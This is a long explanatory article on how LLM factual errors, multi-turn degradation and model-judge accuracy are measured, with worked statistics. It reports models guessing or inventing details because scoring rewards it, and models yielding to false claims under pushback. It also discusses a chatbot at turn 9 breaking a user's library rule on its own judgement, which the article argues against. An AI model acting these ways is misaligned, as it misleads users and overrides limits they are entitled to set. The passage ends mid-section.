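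The measured rate of invented details depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the checking. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of runs on routine tasks and 40% to 73% of runs on prompts designed to provoke inventions. Overall, 24% of runs contained an invented package, but that figure depends on how many provocative prompts they included. These rates, like Krishna's and Churilov's, come from single requests, so they can't show whether models invent packages more often by turn 40 of a conversation.

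### From false claims to faulty replies

A reply that makes more claims is more likely to contain a false one, just as a reply that must follow more constraints is more likely to break one. If 1% of claims are false and a reply makes 20 independent claims, the chance that it contains an error is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). With five claims, it is about 5%. A model can therefore reduce the share of its replies that contain errors by making fewer claims, even if its claims are no more accurate.

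OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both kinds of rate for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The model could search the web. Another model with web access checked its claims and agreed with human checkers 75% of the time. The figures come from the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
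|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two error rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal, at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of replies, but the first includes minor errors and the second counts only major ones. The model makes 7.2 correct claims per reply, which implies about 7.5 claims in total, of which 0.34 are wrong on average. If errors were independent, about 29% of replies would contain at least one, major or minor. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but it could be several times the 4.8% in the table.

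The choice of rate also changes the size of the reported improvement. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer errors per claim but had 78% fewer replies with a major error. The rate per reply fell further partly because gpt-5-thinking made fewer claims per reply, and perhaps because it reduced major errors more than minor ones.

For a later model, GPT-5.5, the error rate per claim improved much more than the error rate per reply. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because they made more claims. In a hypothetical case where 10% of claims are wrong and each reply makes ten claims, 65% of replies contain an error. If the share of wrong claims falls by 23%, to 7.7%, but replies grow to 12 or 13 claims, 62% to 65% of replies still contain an error. The longer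 replies may be more useful, but a user who needs a reply with no errors gains almost nothing.

### Conversations that users flagged

The GPT-5.5 figures come from harder prompts than the GPT-5 figures do. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the newer models reply. The system card for GPT-5.6 also reports whether the model repeats the error the user flagged. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 overall but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

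According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and was less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. OpenAI warns against reading these error rates as estimates for ordinary use, where the rates are much lower. Like MultiChallenge, the test consists of cases that earlier models failed.

This selection also favours new models over the ones that produced the flagged errors. Suppose two equally good models each make an error in 10% of conversations, at random. In conversations selected because the first model made an error, its recorded failure rate is 100%, while the second model's is about 10%, so the second looks ten times better. Comparing two models that both came after the flagged replies avoids this problem, as does using only conversations flagged for a third model's errors.

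The test works well for checking whether a known mistake has gone away. It can't find errors that users never noticed, such as a plausible citation that nobody looked up, and those may be the most harmful. The reasoning setting also matters, because Astra's advantage was largest when the models had little time to reason. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) notes that OpenAI's launch post gave each score as the highest achieved at any effort setting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its evaluations. For users who choose a fast setting, results at that setting are more useful.

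### Guessing and "I don't know"

A model can decline to answer a factual question instead of inventing an answer, so each question can end up right, wrong or unanswered. The table below shows results on SimpleQA without web access. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the results for two of the models, and the GPT-5 system card gives those for gpt-5-thinking. The last two columns show the same wrong answers as a share of smaller totals.

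| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, out of questions attempted | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

A "hallucination rate" could be the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, or the share of its answers that are wrong when it does answer. On the first measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini does better than gpt-5-thinking (26% against 40%), but on the second it does worse (54% against 42%). The second measure matters more to a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

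The last column shows the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it left unanswered. This rate can make a knowledgeable model look worse than one that gives far more wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets nine wrong and leaves one unanswered has a rate of 90%, or nine out of ten. A model that gets 20 right and 40 wrong and leaves 40 unanswered has a rate of only 50%, though it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Publishing the right, wrong and unanswered shares separately lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

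Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that both training and testing encourage models to guess. Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They show that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't make that distinction for facts it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The options of a rarely used library may be similarly hard to infer, which would fit HalluHard's finding that most models had higher hallucination rates for Elixir and Scala than for Python.

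Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but training it to do well on most benchmarks teaches it to guess instead. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include IFEval, the early test of instruction following, and SWE-bench, which scores software repairs by running tests. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives an acceptable reply that contains invented details.

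Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and take away t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain, whereas under ordinary scoring the same answer is worth 0.8. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

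The mathematics shows that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but not how much of the models' guessing it causes. In the SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini while getting only two percentage points fewer right, so a model can guess much less with little loss of accuracy. A smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues also fits the theory. They asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that don't exist and others about obscure real ones. The models abstained more often on the nonexistent items and struggled more with the obscure ones, where a guess had some chance of being right.

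*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations for hallucination alongside the argument from scoring, and they call for different remedies. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every possible input. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, who don't count "I don't know" as an error, so by their definition a model that always abstains never hallucinates. The other explanation is that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward agreement over accuracy. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention wouldn't remove that incentive.

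A model could avoid inventing details by declining every request, so a test that rewards abstention also needs questions the model should answer. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from conversations about Korean financial documents. It separately counts answers that contradict the documents or an earlier turn, answers given without evidence, and refusals despite sufficient evidence. Language models asked to find these failures were worst at judging whether a refusal was justified. Anyone using a model to score "I don't know" answers should therefore check its verdicts by hand.

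## How reliability differs from obedience

In the ten-turn illustration, some replies follow every instruction in force but don't work, and others work but break an instruction. *Obedience* is how fully replies follow the instructions in force. *Correctness* is whether what a reply says is true and what it proposes works. A chatbot is *reliable* if its replies are correct every time someone runs the same conversation.

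### Two rates of 80%

| | The reply is correct | The reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies every instruction in force | turns 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8 | turns 3 and 10 |
| Breaks an instruction in force | turns 5 and 9 | none |

Eight of the ten replies are obedient and eight are correct, but only six are both. (Turn 7 counts as obedient because its unwanted summary follows a withdrawn instruction and breaks no current one.) When both rates are 80%, the share of replies that pass on both can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It would be 80% if the same two replies had failed both ways, and about 64% if the failures were independent. A tester has to score obedience and correctness on the same replies to find out how many a user could accept as they stand.

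Many tests score only reliability or only obedience. SEQUOR checks whether a reply satisfies its constraints but not whether the answer is true. A script that breaks a user's rule about libraries would still pass HalluHard's coding questions as long as it contains no invented details.

The ten replies also come from a single run, so they say nothing about reliability. Measuring that means running the same conversation repeatedly.

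### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave models the same tasks in one message and spread over several. The paper first appeared in 2025 and won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICLR. To split the tasks, a process they call "sharding", the researchers had a language model divide each one into single pieces of information and reword each piece as something a user might type. They then joined the pieces back together, in order and shuffled, and dropped any task on which models scored less than 80% of their score with the original wording. Finally, they reviewed every split task by hand.

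In one task, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other details over four more messages. The correct answer is five hours, but a model that responds before the user mentions the melting will answer three hours.

The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, has all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fits the last reply. Nobody tells the assistant that more information is coming. The system extracts and scores each attempted answer. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out, and the best attempt counts. This rule favours the split version, since the single-message version allows only one attempt.

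One single-message control used the original wording, and the other listed all the reworded pieces as bullet points. Scores with the bullet points averaged 95.1% of those with the original wording, so the rewording can't explain much of what happened when the pieces arrived separately.

Laban and colleagues ran about 600 tasks of six kinds on 15 models, ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model, including GPT-4.1, one of the strongest tested, did worse on every kind of task when the information was split up. The average drop was 39%.

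| Task | Original message | Split over several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 |
| API calls (commands to other software) | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The 39% is an average of relative drops. GPT-4.1's summary score fell 13 points, which counts as a 50% drop, while its Python score fell 24 points, which counts as 25%. A programmer who reads "39%" as the loss on coding tasks would overestimate the loss for this model.

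Splitting the task across messages did no harm on a seventh task, translation, where each message added two sentences to a document. Each new pair can be translated without revising the earlier ones. Splitting seems to cause problems when new information changes the whole answer, as a new requirement for a program often does.

The scores measure correctness, not obedience. A wrong Python function scores zero whether the chatbot ignored one of the user's requirements or followed them all but introduced a bug.

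### Aptitude and unreliability

Suppose one assistant scores 70 on every run of a task, while another scores 100 in seven runs out of ten and 0 in the other three. Both average 70, but the gap between the best and worst runs is 0 for the steady assistant and 100 for the erratic one. To capture this difference, Laban and colleagues calculate three figures from the scores S_1 to S_N of N runs of the same task:

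average performance = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = (90th percentile) − (10th percentile)

They then average each figure over all the tasks. The steady assistant has an aptitude of 70 and an unreliability of 0, and the erratic one has 100 for both.

Which assistant is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a bad run. The erratic assistant succeeds on 70% of runs, so a programmer with good tests who runs it up to three times has a 97.3% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.3^3). But if a job needs three successes in a row, the chance is only 34.3% (0.7^3).

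Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the assistant has a 70% chance on each task. An average over many tasks doesn't show that the chance is the same on each one. Laban and colleagues illustrate this with two ways an assistant could average 60 on ten tasks, each run ten times. The last column, added here, gives the chance that a randomly chosen task would be solved three times in a row.

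| Pattern | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability | Three successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Nine tasks solved in six or seven runs, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 | 27% |

In the experiment, splitting the information across several messages lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Averaged over the models, aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, and unreliability rose from about 24 points to 50. When all the information came in a single message, the stronger models were also more reliable. GPT-4.1's unreliability was 14 points, compared with 49 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. That advantage mostly disappeared in split conversations, where GPT-4.1's unreliability was 47 points and Llama's was 56.

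Laban and colleagues conclude that models in split conversations become much less reliable but only slightly less able. Their definitions exaggerate the contrast. Four of the six tasks are scored as either right or wrong. With ten runs, any such task with at least two successes and two failures gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. If a model went from eight successes in ten runs to two, its average would fall from 80 to 20, but both of those scores would remain at 100. "Aptitude" here is closer to whether a model can ever solve the task than to how well it usually does.

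Unreliability also measures consistency of any kind, so a model that fails every run gets a perfect score of 0. The share of tasks solved in every run is a simpler measure, and it matches what most users mean by reliable.

Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. Developers can do this by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability with the original message fell from 17.8 points to 2.8, but in split conversations it was still about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the later ones.

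Laban and colleagues split 31 of the more complex tasks into one to eight pieces, sending one piece per message. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two. The researchers conclude that further splitting makes little difference. That holds for GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising, to 71 points with eight pieces.

### Why the answers get worse

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for behaviour that went with low scores, and offer four explanations.

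Models answer too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the model made its first attempt in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Models also build on old answers when they should discard them. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in split conversations than in single-message ones, at 850 characters against 668. Models also neglect the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of citations went to documents from the latest message and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Finally, longer replies go with lower scores, perhaps because they contain more assumptions that the model later treats as the user's requirements. Python scores averaged 55.3 in runs with the shortest replies and 42.5 in those with the longest, though API calls showed the opposite pattern.

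These results are correlations. Some hard tasks may also lead a model to answer at once, which would produce the gap between early and late answers even if answering early did not itself make the answers worse. The comparison of long and short replies is better controlled because it uses runs of the same task by the same model, but a run that has already gone wrong may need longer replies.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of earlier replies directly. They took finished split conversations, replaced every reply but the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points across five models and the same six kinds of task, but scores for API calls rose by 22.3 points and those for Python fell by 13.3. The most likely reason for the Python decline is that the earlier replies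 in a coding task contain the program the model is revising, so deleting them removes useful work along with the mistakes.

On the right-or-wrong tasks, the replacement turned 50.9% of failures into successes and 14.7% of successes into failures. There were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with, so the net gain was only 108 of 1,924 conversations, or less than 6%. Because some results would have changed on any rerun, Li and colleagues also reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, selected from those that had gone badly, with and without the replacement. Scores were 36 points higher with it, so the model's own replies caused much of the poor performance in conversations like these.

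Restating the requirements helps, but less than one might expect. Laban and colleagues tried it in two ways on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces split over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Split, with each message repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
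| Split, then a final message restating everything | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating the requirements in the final message recovers about half the loss. That message contains the same list of requirements as the single message in the second row, and adds that the earlier answers were wrong, yet GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower. The difference must come from what is already in the conversation. This remedy also requires knowing which message will be the last. A general hint in the system message that the user might not give all the information at once, and that GPT-4o could ask questions, raised its average by only about one point.

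Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one. Users can ask the chatbot to gather everything they have told it into one request, then paste that request into the new conversation. They should check the request first, since the new conversation will lack any requirement it leaves out.

### Newer models

The 15 models are now old, and some results differ for newer models. When Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the average fall was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points across the six kinds of task and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o.

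Coding has improved most. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original tasks and ran them on eight models, scoring only the final reply. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% when the task was given in a single message to 55.4% when it was split across several, but the strongest models lost very little on code. The "clarified" column covers conversations in which the user also asked two questions about a requirement without changing it.

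| Model | Code, one message | Code, split | Code, split and clarified | Database, one message | Database, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% | 95% | 90% | 93% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 88% | 58% | 94% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 41% | 43% | 86% | 38% |

Claude Sonnet 5's score on code fell 30 points after two harmless questions, so a good score in one kind of conversation doesn't guarantee a good score in a slightly different kind.

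Five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 split database tasks, although they differ greatly in size and ability. GPT-4.1 had scored a similar 46% on the original version more than a year earlier. A cluster this tight may mean that something in the remaining tasks makes any model fail, such as a final message that doesn't prompt it to write out the whole query. A habit shared by all the models would produce the same cluster. Until someone checks those tasks individually, the code results are better evidence of how much models have improved.

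All of these experiments split a task that the user could have stated at the start. Programmers more often ask for something, get it, and then ask for a change. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tests this with 542 programming tasks of eight turns each, on six models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation, and later turns rarely restored it. Requests to handle errors or accept more kinds of input did the most damage. A tester has to rerun the earlier tests after every turn, because the tests for the latest request alone would miss these failures.

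A stronger model lost fewer points on requests that weren't pieces of one task. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups that depended on the conversation. This 6.1-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests and may have marked properly reused information as unsupported. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but it started lower, at 57.6%.

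### Unreliable models or unhelpful users

Laban and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test and don't claim that it measures ordinary use. Their simulated user always reveals everything needed by the last turn and never gives up in frustration, so they think the real losses are probably larger. All the tasks are in English and have answers that can be scored by a program or against a fixed standard.

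The simulated user also rarely objects when the assistant makes a wrong assumption. It simply moves on to the next piece, which could make the measured losses too large. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may reasonably take this silence as approval. They see an early answer as a sensible guess at what a typical user wants, and attribute the failure to communication between user and model rather than to the model's ability.

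The researchers repeated the experiment with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2's average over four kinds of task fell from about 91% to 48.5%, so the odd order in the original wasn't the main problem. They then added a second model, which rewrote the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. This raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6%. As in DriftBench, having the information available wasn't enough. A system that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them when needed raised GPT-4o-mini only from 53.6% to 56.5%, compared with 73.9% with the rewritten request.

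Those results support part of the argument, but Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the user's messages leave out information the model needs. That explanation can't be true at the end of these conversations, when the user has stated every requirement. The rewriting model worked from the same messages, helped only by some general guidelines. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training that teaches models to treat a task split across several messages like the same task given in one, and it closed much of the gap. The original test sets have only about 100 tasks of each kind, so small differences between methods are hard to trust, but the improvement appeared in five models.

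Chen and colleagues propose a more specific explanation: models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect. In one of their examples, the user is buying four bags, considers buying two, and decides to stay with four, so the right answer doesn't change. Yet a proposal that the user rejected lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and one that the user accepted lowered it by 5.6. Two neutral questions lowered it by 4.4 points, so about half of the loss from a rejected proposal may come from the added conversation alone. The new errors often contained the rejected value, as the explanation predicts.

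Rejected proposals caused a similar loss of 7.5 points when the whole exchange was in a single message, so a model can confuse what is in effect even without a long conversation. A model that acts on a rejected proposal both disobeys the user's instruction and gets the answer wrong.

### When obeying makes the answer wrong

Sometimes no reply can both follow the user's instructions and be correct. Suppose a user asks for five Python libraries that read an obscure file format, and only three exist. A chatbot can reach five only by inventing two or including libraries that do something else. It would do best to list the three and say it found no others, but a program that counts the items in the list would fail that reply and pass one with two invented libraries.

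If a question asks for five libraries but fewer exist, the scoring rule should accept a shorter list as long as the reply explains why it is shorter. As in other tests that reward abstention, some questions should have a full answer, which in this case means five real libraries.

A question can rest on a false premise without containing any instruction to break. If a user asks which argument makes json.loads skip comments, "allow_comments", the detail invented in turn 10, fits the question even though no such argument exists. To answer correctly, the chatbot should say so and suggest removing the comments before loading the file. Scorers should check that the reply corrects the premise, because a reply that only offers code for removing comments leaves the user believing that the argument exists.

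The user may then insist that the argument exists and that they used it last week. This is a form of *pushback*, a message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure in what the assistant did. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes research, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, on how seven models respond to this kind of pressure in long conversations. The researchers repeated false statements to the models, argued with them more and more forcefully, and gave them a second chance to correct their mistakes. Three of the models came from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

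GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm false statements after hearing them repeatedly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics, so they may also be easier to mislead about rarely used libraries. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably tell what it meant. Its rank may reflect the scoring more than the model. All seven models are old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a chatbot today.

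Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during a conversation, which the researchers call "reverberation". If a tester asks about the statement only once, at the end of the conversation, the model may accept or reject it, depending partly on when the question comes.

Four of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected their errors every time they were given a second chance. A perfect score is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that changes its answer after any objection will also abandon its wrong answers. The test also has to include objections to correct answers.

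Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and the user objects to all 20 wrong ones and to ten of the right ones. A chatbot that never changes its answer ends with 80 right. One that always gives in ends with 90 if it replaces every wrong answer with a right one, even though it also abandons ten right ones. This gain depends on the user being right in two out of three objections. If the user objected to 40 right answers instead of ten, the same chatbot would end with only 60. The two rates that matter are how often the model corrects a wrong answer after pushback and how often it abandons a right one. Averaging them would conceal a model that agrees with everyone.

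### Whether a user's limits should bind

At turn 9 of the illustration, the chatbot uses pandas although the user asked for only the standard library. The script works and may well be shorter than one that follows the rule. One could argue that the user wanted a good monthly report and got one, so marking the reply as a failure puts the instruction's wording above its purpose.

One reason to hold the chatbot to the rule is that the user may need it for reasons the conversation doesn't mention. Many limits that look like preferences come from facts about the job. The script may have to run on a server where nobody can install packages, or the user's employer may have to approve each one. Users seldom explain such things, and they shouldn't have to. If the server doesn't have pandas, the script won't work there. The table at the start of this section counts turn 9 as correct only because the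 test machine has pandas installed.

A rule also saves work only if the user can count on it. Someone who knows that the scripts never use outside packages doesn't have to read the import lines. If the chatbot breaks the rule whenever it judges another solution better, the user has to check every reply, including the many that comply. The chatbot's judgement may also be wrong, and the experiments with split tasks give a reason not to rely on it, since models guessed what the user wanted and then failed to drop those guesses.

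However, some rules rest on a mistake. A user might ban pandas because they wrongly think it costs money, or set a rule at turn 1 and forget it by turn 40. Silent obedience then makes the code worse for no reason, and a good colleague would speak up. The chatbot can do this without breaking the rule by writing the report with the standard library and mentioning that pandas would make the script much shorter. The user can then lift the rule with one message, as at turn 8. If no solution exists within the limits, the chatbot can say so and ask which limit to relax.

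This argument for obedience covers only what the user is entitled to decide. A user can decide which packages a script may use, but not whether json.loads accepts a certain argument or whether a fifth library exists. Scorers can apply the same distinction by excusing a reply that breaks an instruction only if following it would have been impossible or required a false statement, and only if the reply says so. Under that rule, an honest list of three libraries passes and the script at turn 9 still fails.

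## Checking the judge and the margin of error

Applying scoring rules to thousands of replies usually requires a model judge, and the judge makes mistakes. To find out how many, testers have people label a sample of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compare the two sets of labels. The sample must include replies that the judge passed, since any violations it missed are among them. Studies most often report the percentage of labels on which people and the judge agree, but even with such a sample, that percentage can be high for a judge that finds very few violations.

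### What overall agreement hides

DriftBench, the test of research plans under pressure, shows how this happens. One of its judges checked proposals constraint by constraint, and people labelled 486 of the same items. Kruthof reports that people found 61 constraints stretched or violated. The judge missed 48 of them and flagged 13 others that people considered satisfied. It still agreed with people on 425 of the 486 items, or 87.4%. A judge that passed everything would have agreed just as often, because people marked 425 items as satisfied.

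Two separate rates expose the problem:

sensitivity = (violations the judge flags) ÷ (all violations)

specificity = (compliant replies the judge clears) ÷ (all compliant replies)

This judge had a sensitivity of 21% and a specificity of 97%. Some papers count a correct reply as the "positive" case, which swaps the meanings of the two terms, so figures from different papers are only directly comparable if they use the same definitions.

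Cohen's kappa, another common measure, adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kruthof also compared the judge with simple programs that look for numbers such as budgets and sample sizes. They agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 checks, but kappa was only 0.16. The programs flagged 0.5% of the items and the judge flagged 3.9%, and at those rates they would agree about 95.6% of the time by chance. A low kappa signals a problem but doesn't show whether the judge misses violations or raises false alarms.

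### Prepared replies and human labels

The next table applies these measures to SEQUOR's judge and to two judges from DriftBench. The last column shows how often a judge that passed everything would agree with the labels.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall agreement | Agreement if everything passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEQUOR, prepared replies | 98.8% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 50.0% |
| DriftBench, whole proposals | 16.7% (5 of 30) | 97.5% (77 of 79) | 75.2% | 72.5% |
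| DriftBench, single constraints | 21.3% (13 of 61) | 96.9% (412 of 425) | 87.4% | 87.4% |

For SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, two models each wrote one reply meant to follow the constraint and one meant to break it. All four candidate judges were better at recognising violations than at confirming compliance. GLM-4.7 recognised 91.1% of the compliant replies, but the researchers chose GPT-oss-120B, which recognised 88.3%, because it was more efficient.

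If this judge's false alarms are independent, a reply that satisfies three constraints has a 69% chance of passing (0.883³). In the Add regime, which goes from one constraint to three, even a perfect model's measured score would therefore fall by almost 20 points.

The validation labels each reply by what the model was told to write, and the researchers checked only some of the replies by hand. If a model tried to follow a rule and failed, the judge was right to reject the reply, but the validation counts this as the judge's error, so the true specificity is higher than 88.3%. A reply written to break a rule probably does so more obviously than one that breaks it by accident at turn 30, so the judge's sensitivity in ordinary conversations may be lower than the measured 98.8%.

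DriftBench used replies that models had written in the normal course of the test. Human raters found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals, but the judge gave only five of those 30 a score of 2 or lower, which indicates a clear violation. The judge, unlike the human raters, also saw the model's closing checklist, which nearly always indicated compliance. This difference may explain some of the gap.

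The raters also disagreed. In one set of 55 proposals, the three raters flagged 31, 46 and 86 violations. Kruthof reasonably used the median of their labels, but the judge's sensitivity would be different if it were measured against any one rater's labels.

DriftBench's two main judges also differed in strictness. On the same runs, GPT-5.4's adherence scores averaged 0.535 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6's on the five-level scale, and the gap was about the same with and without pressure from the user. When the original judges scored 49 of the runs again, they gave the same adherence score 95.9% of the time, which shows consistency but not accuracy.

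HalluHard's judge has to check sources as well as read replies. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours extracting and checking more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. Fan and colleagues report how often each automatic judge agreed with the postgraduates' consensus.

| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
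| HalluHard's judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge leads SAFE by about six points, or roughly seven claims, at deciding whether a source supports a claim. That margin is small because all the claims come from ten replies. In a second check, a person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on sources and 86% of those on content. The reviewer saw the judge's verdict first, which may have made agreement more likely.

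Many of the judge's errors came from applying the rules too strictly. It rejected one real article because the citation gave the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. When checking content, it sometimes required the source's exact wording and at other times accepted claims that went beyond the source. The percentages don't separate false alarms from inventions the judge missed, so they aren't enough to correct HalluHard's hallucination rates.

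### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A tester who knows both sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true violation rate. The replies that the judge flags consist of the violations it catches and its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

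Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

The correction can move a rate in either direction. Suppose SEQUOR's judge flags 20% of replies and DriftBench's judge of whole proposals flags 5%.

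| | SEQUOR's judge | DriftBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Observed violation rate | 20% | 5% |
| Corrected violation rate | 9.5% | 17.5% |
| Per 1,000 replies: violations caught | 94 | 29 |
| Per 1,000 replies: false alarms | 106 | 21 |
| Per 1,000 replies: violations missed | 1 | 146 |

SEQUOR's observed rate is about twice its corrected rate because more than half the judge's flags are false alarms. DriftBench's observed rate is less than a third of its corrected rate because the judge misses five violations in six. Comparing only the observed rates would suggest that SEQUOR's replies were four times as bad as DriftBench's, but DriftBench's corrected rate is higher.

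When a tester subtracts one rate from another, the false alarms cancel out, so correcting the difference only requires dividing it by the formula's denominator. For SEQUOR's judge, the denominator is 0.871 (0.988 + 0.883 − 1), so the average fall of 26.1 points with a single constraint becomes about 30 points. A judge whose error rates stay the same throughout the conversation makes drift look smaller than it is. It can't make drift appear where none exists, although a judge that became stricter with later replies could.

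### How uncertain the correction is

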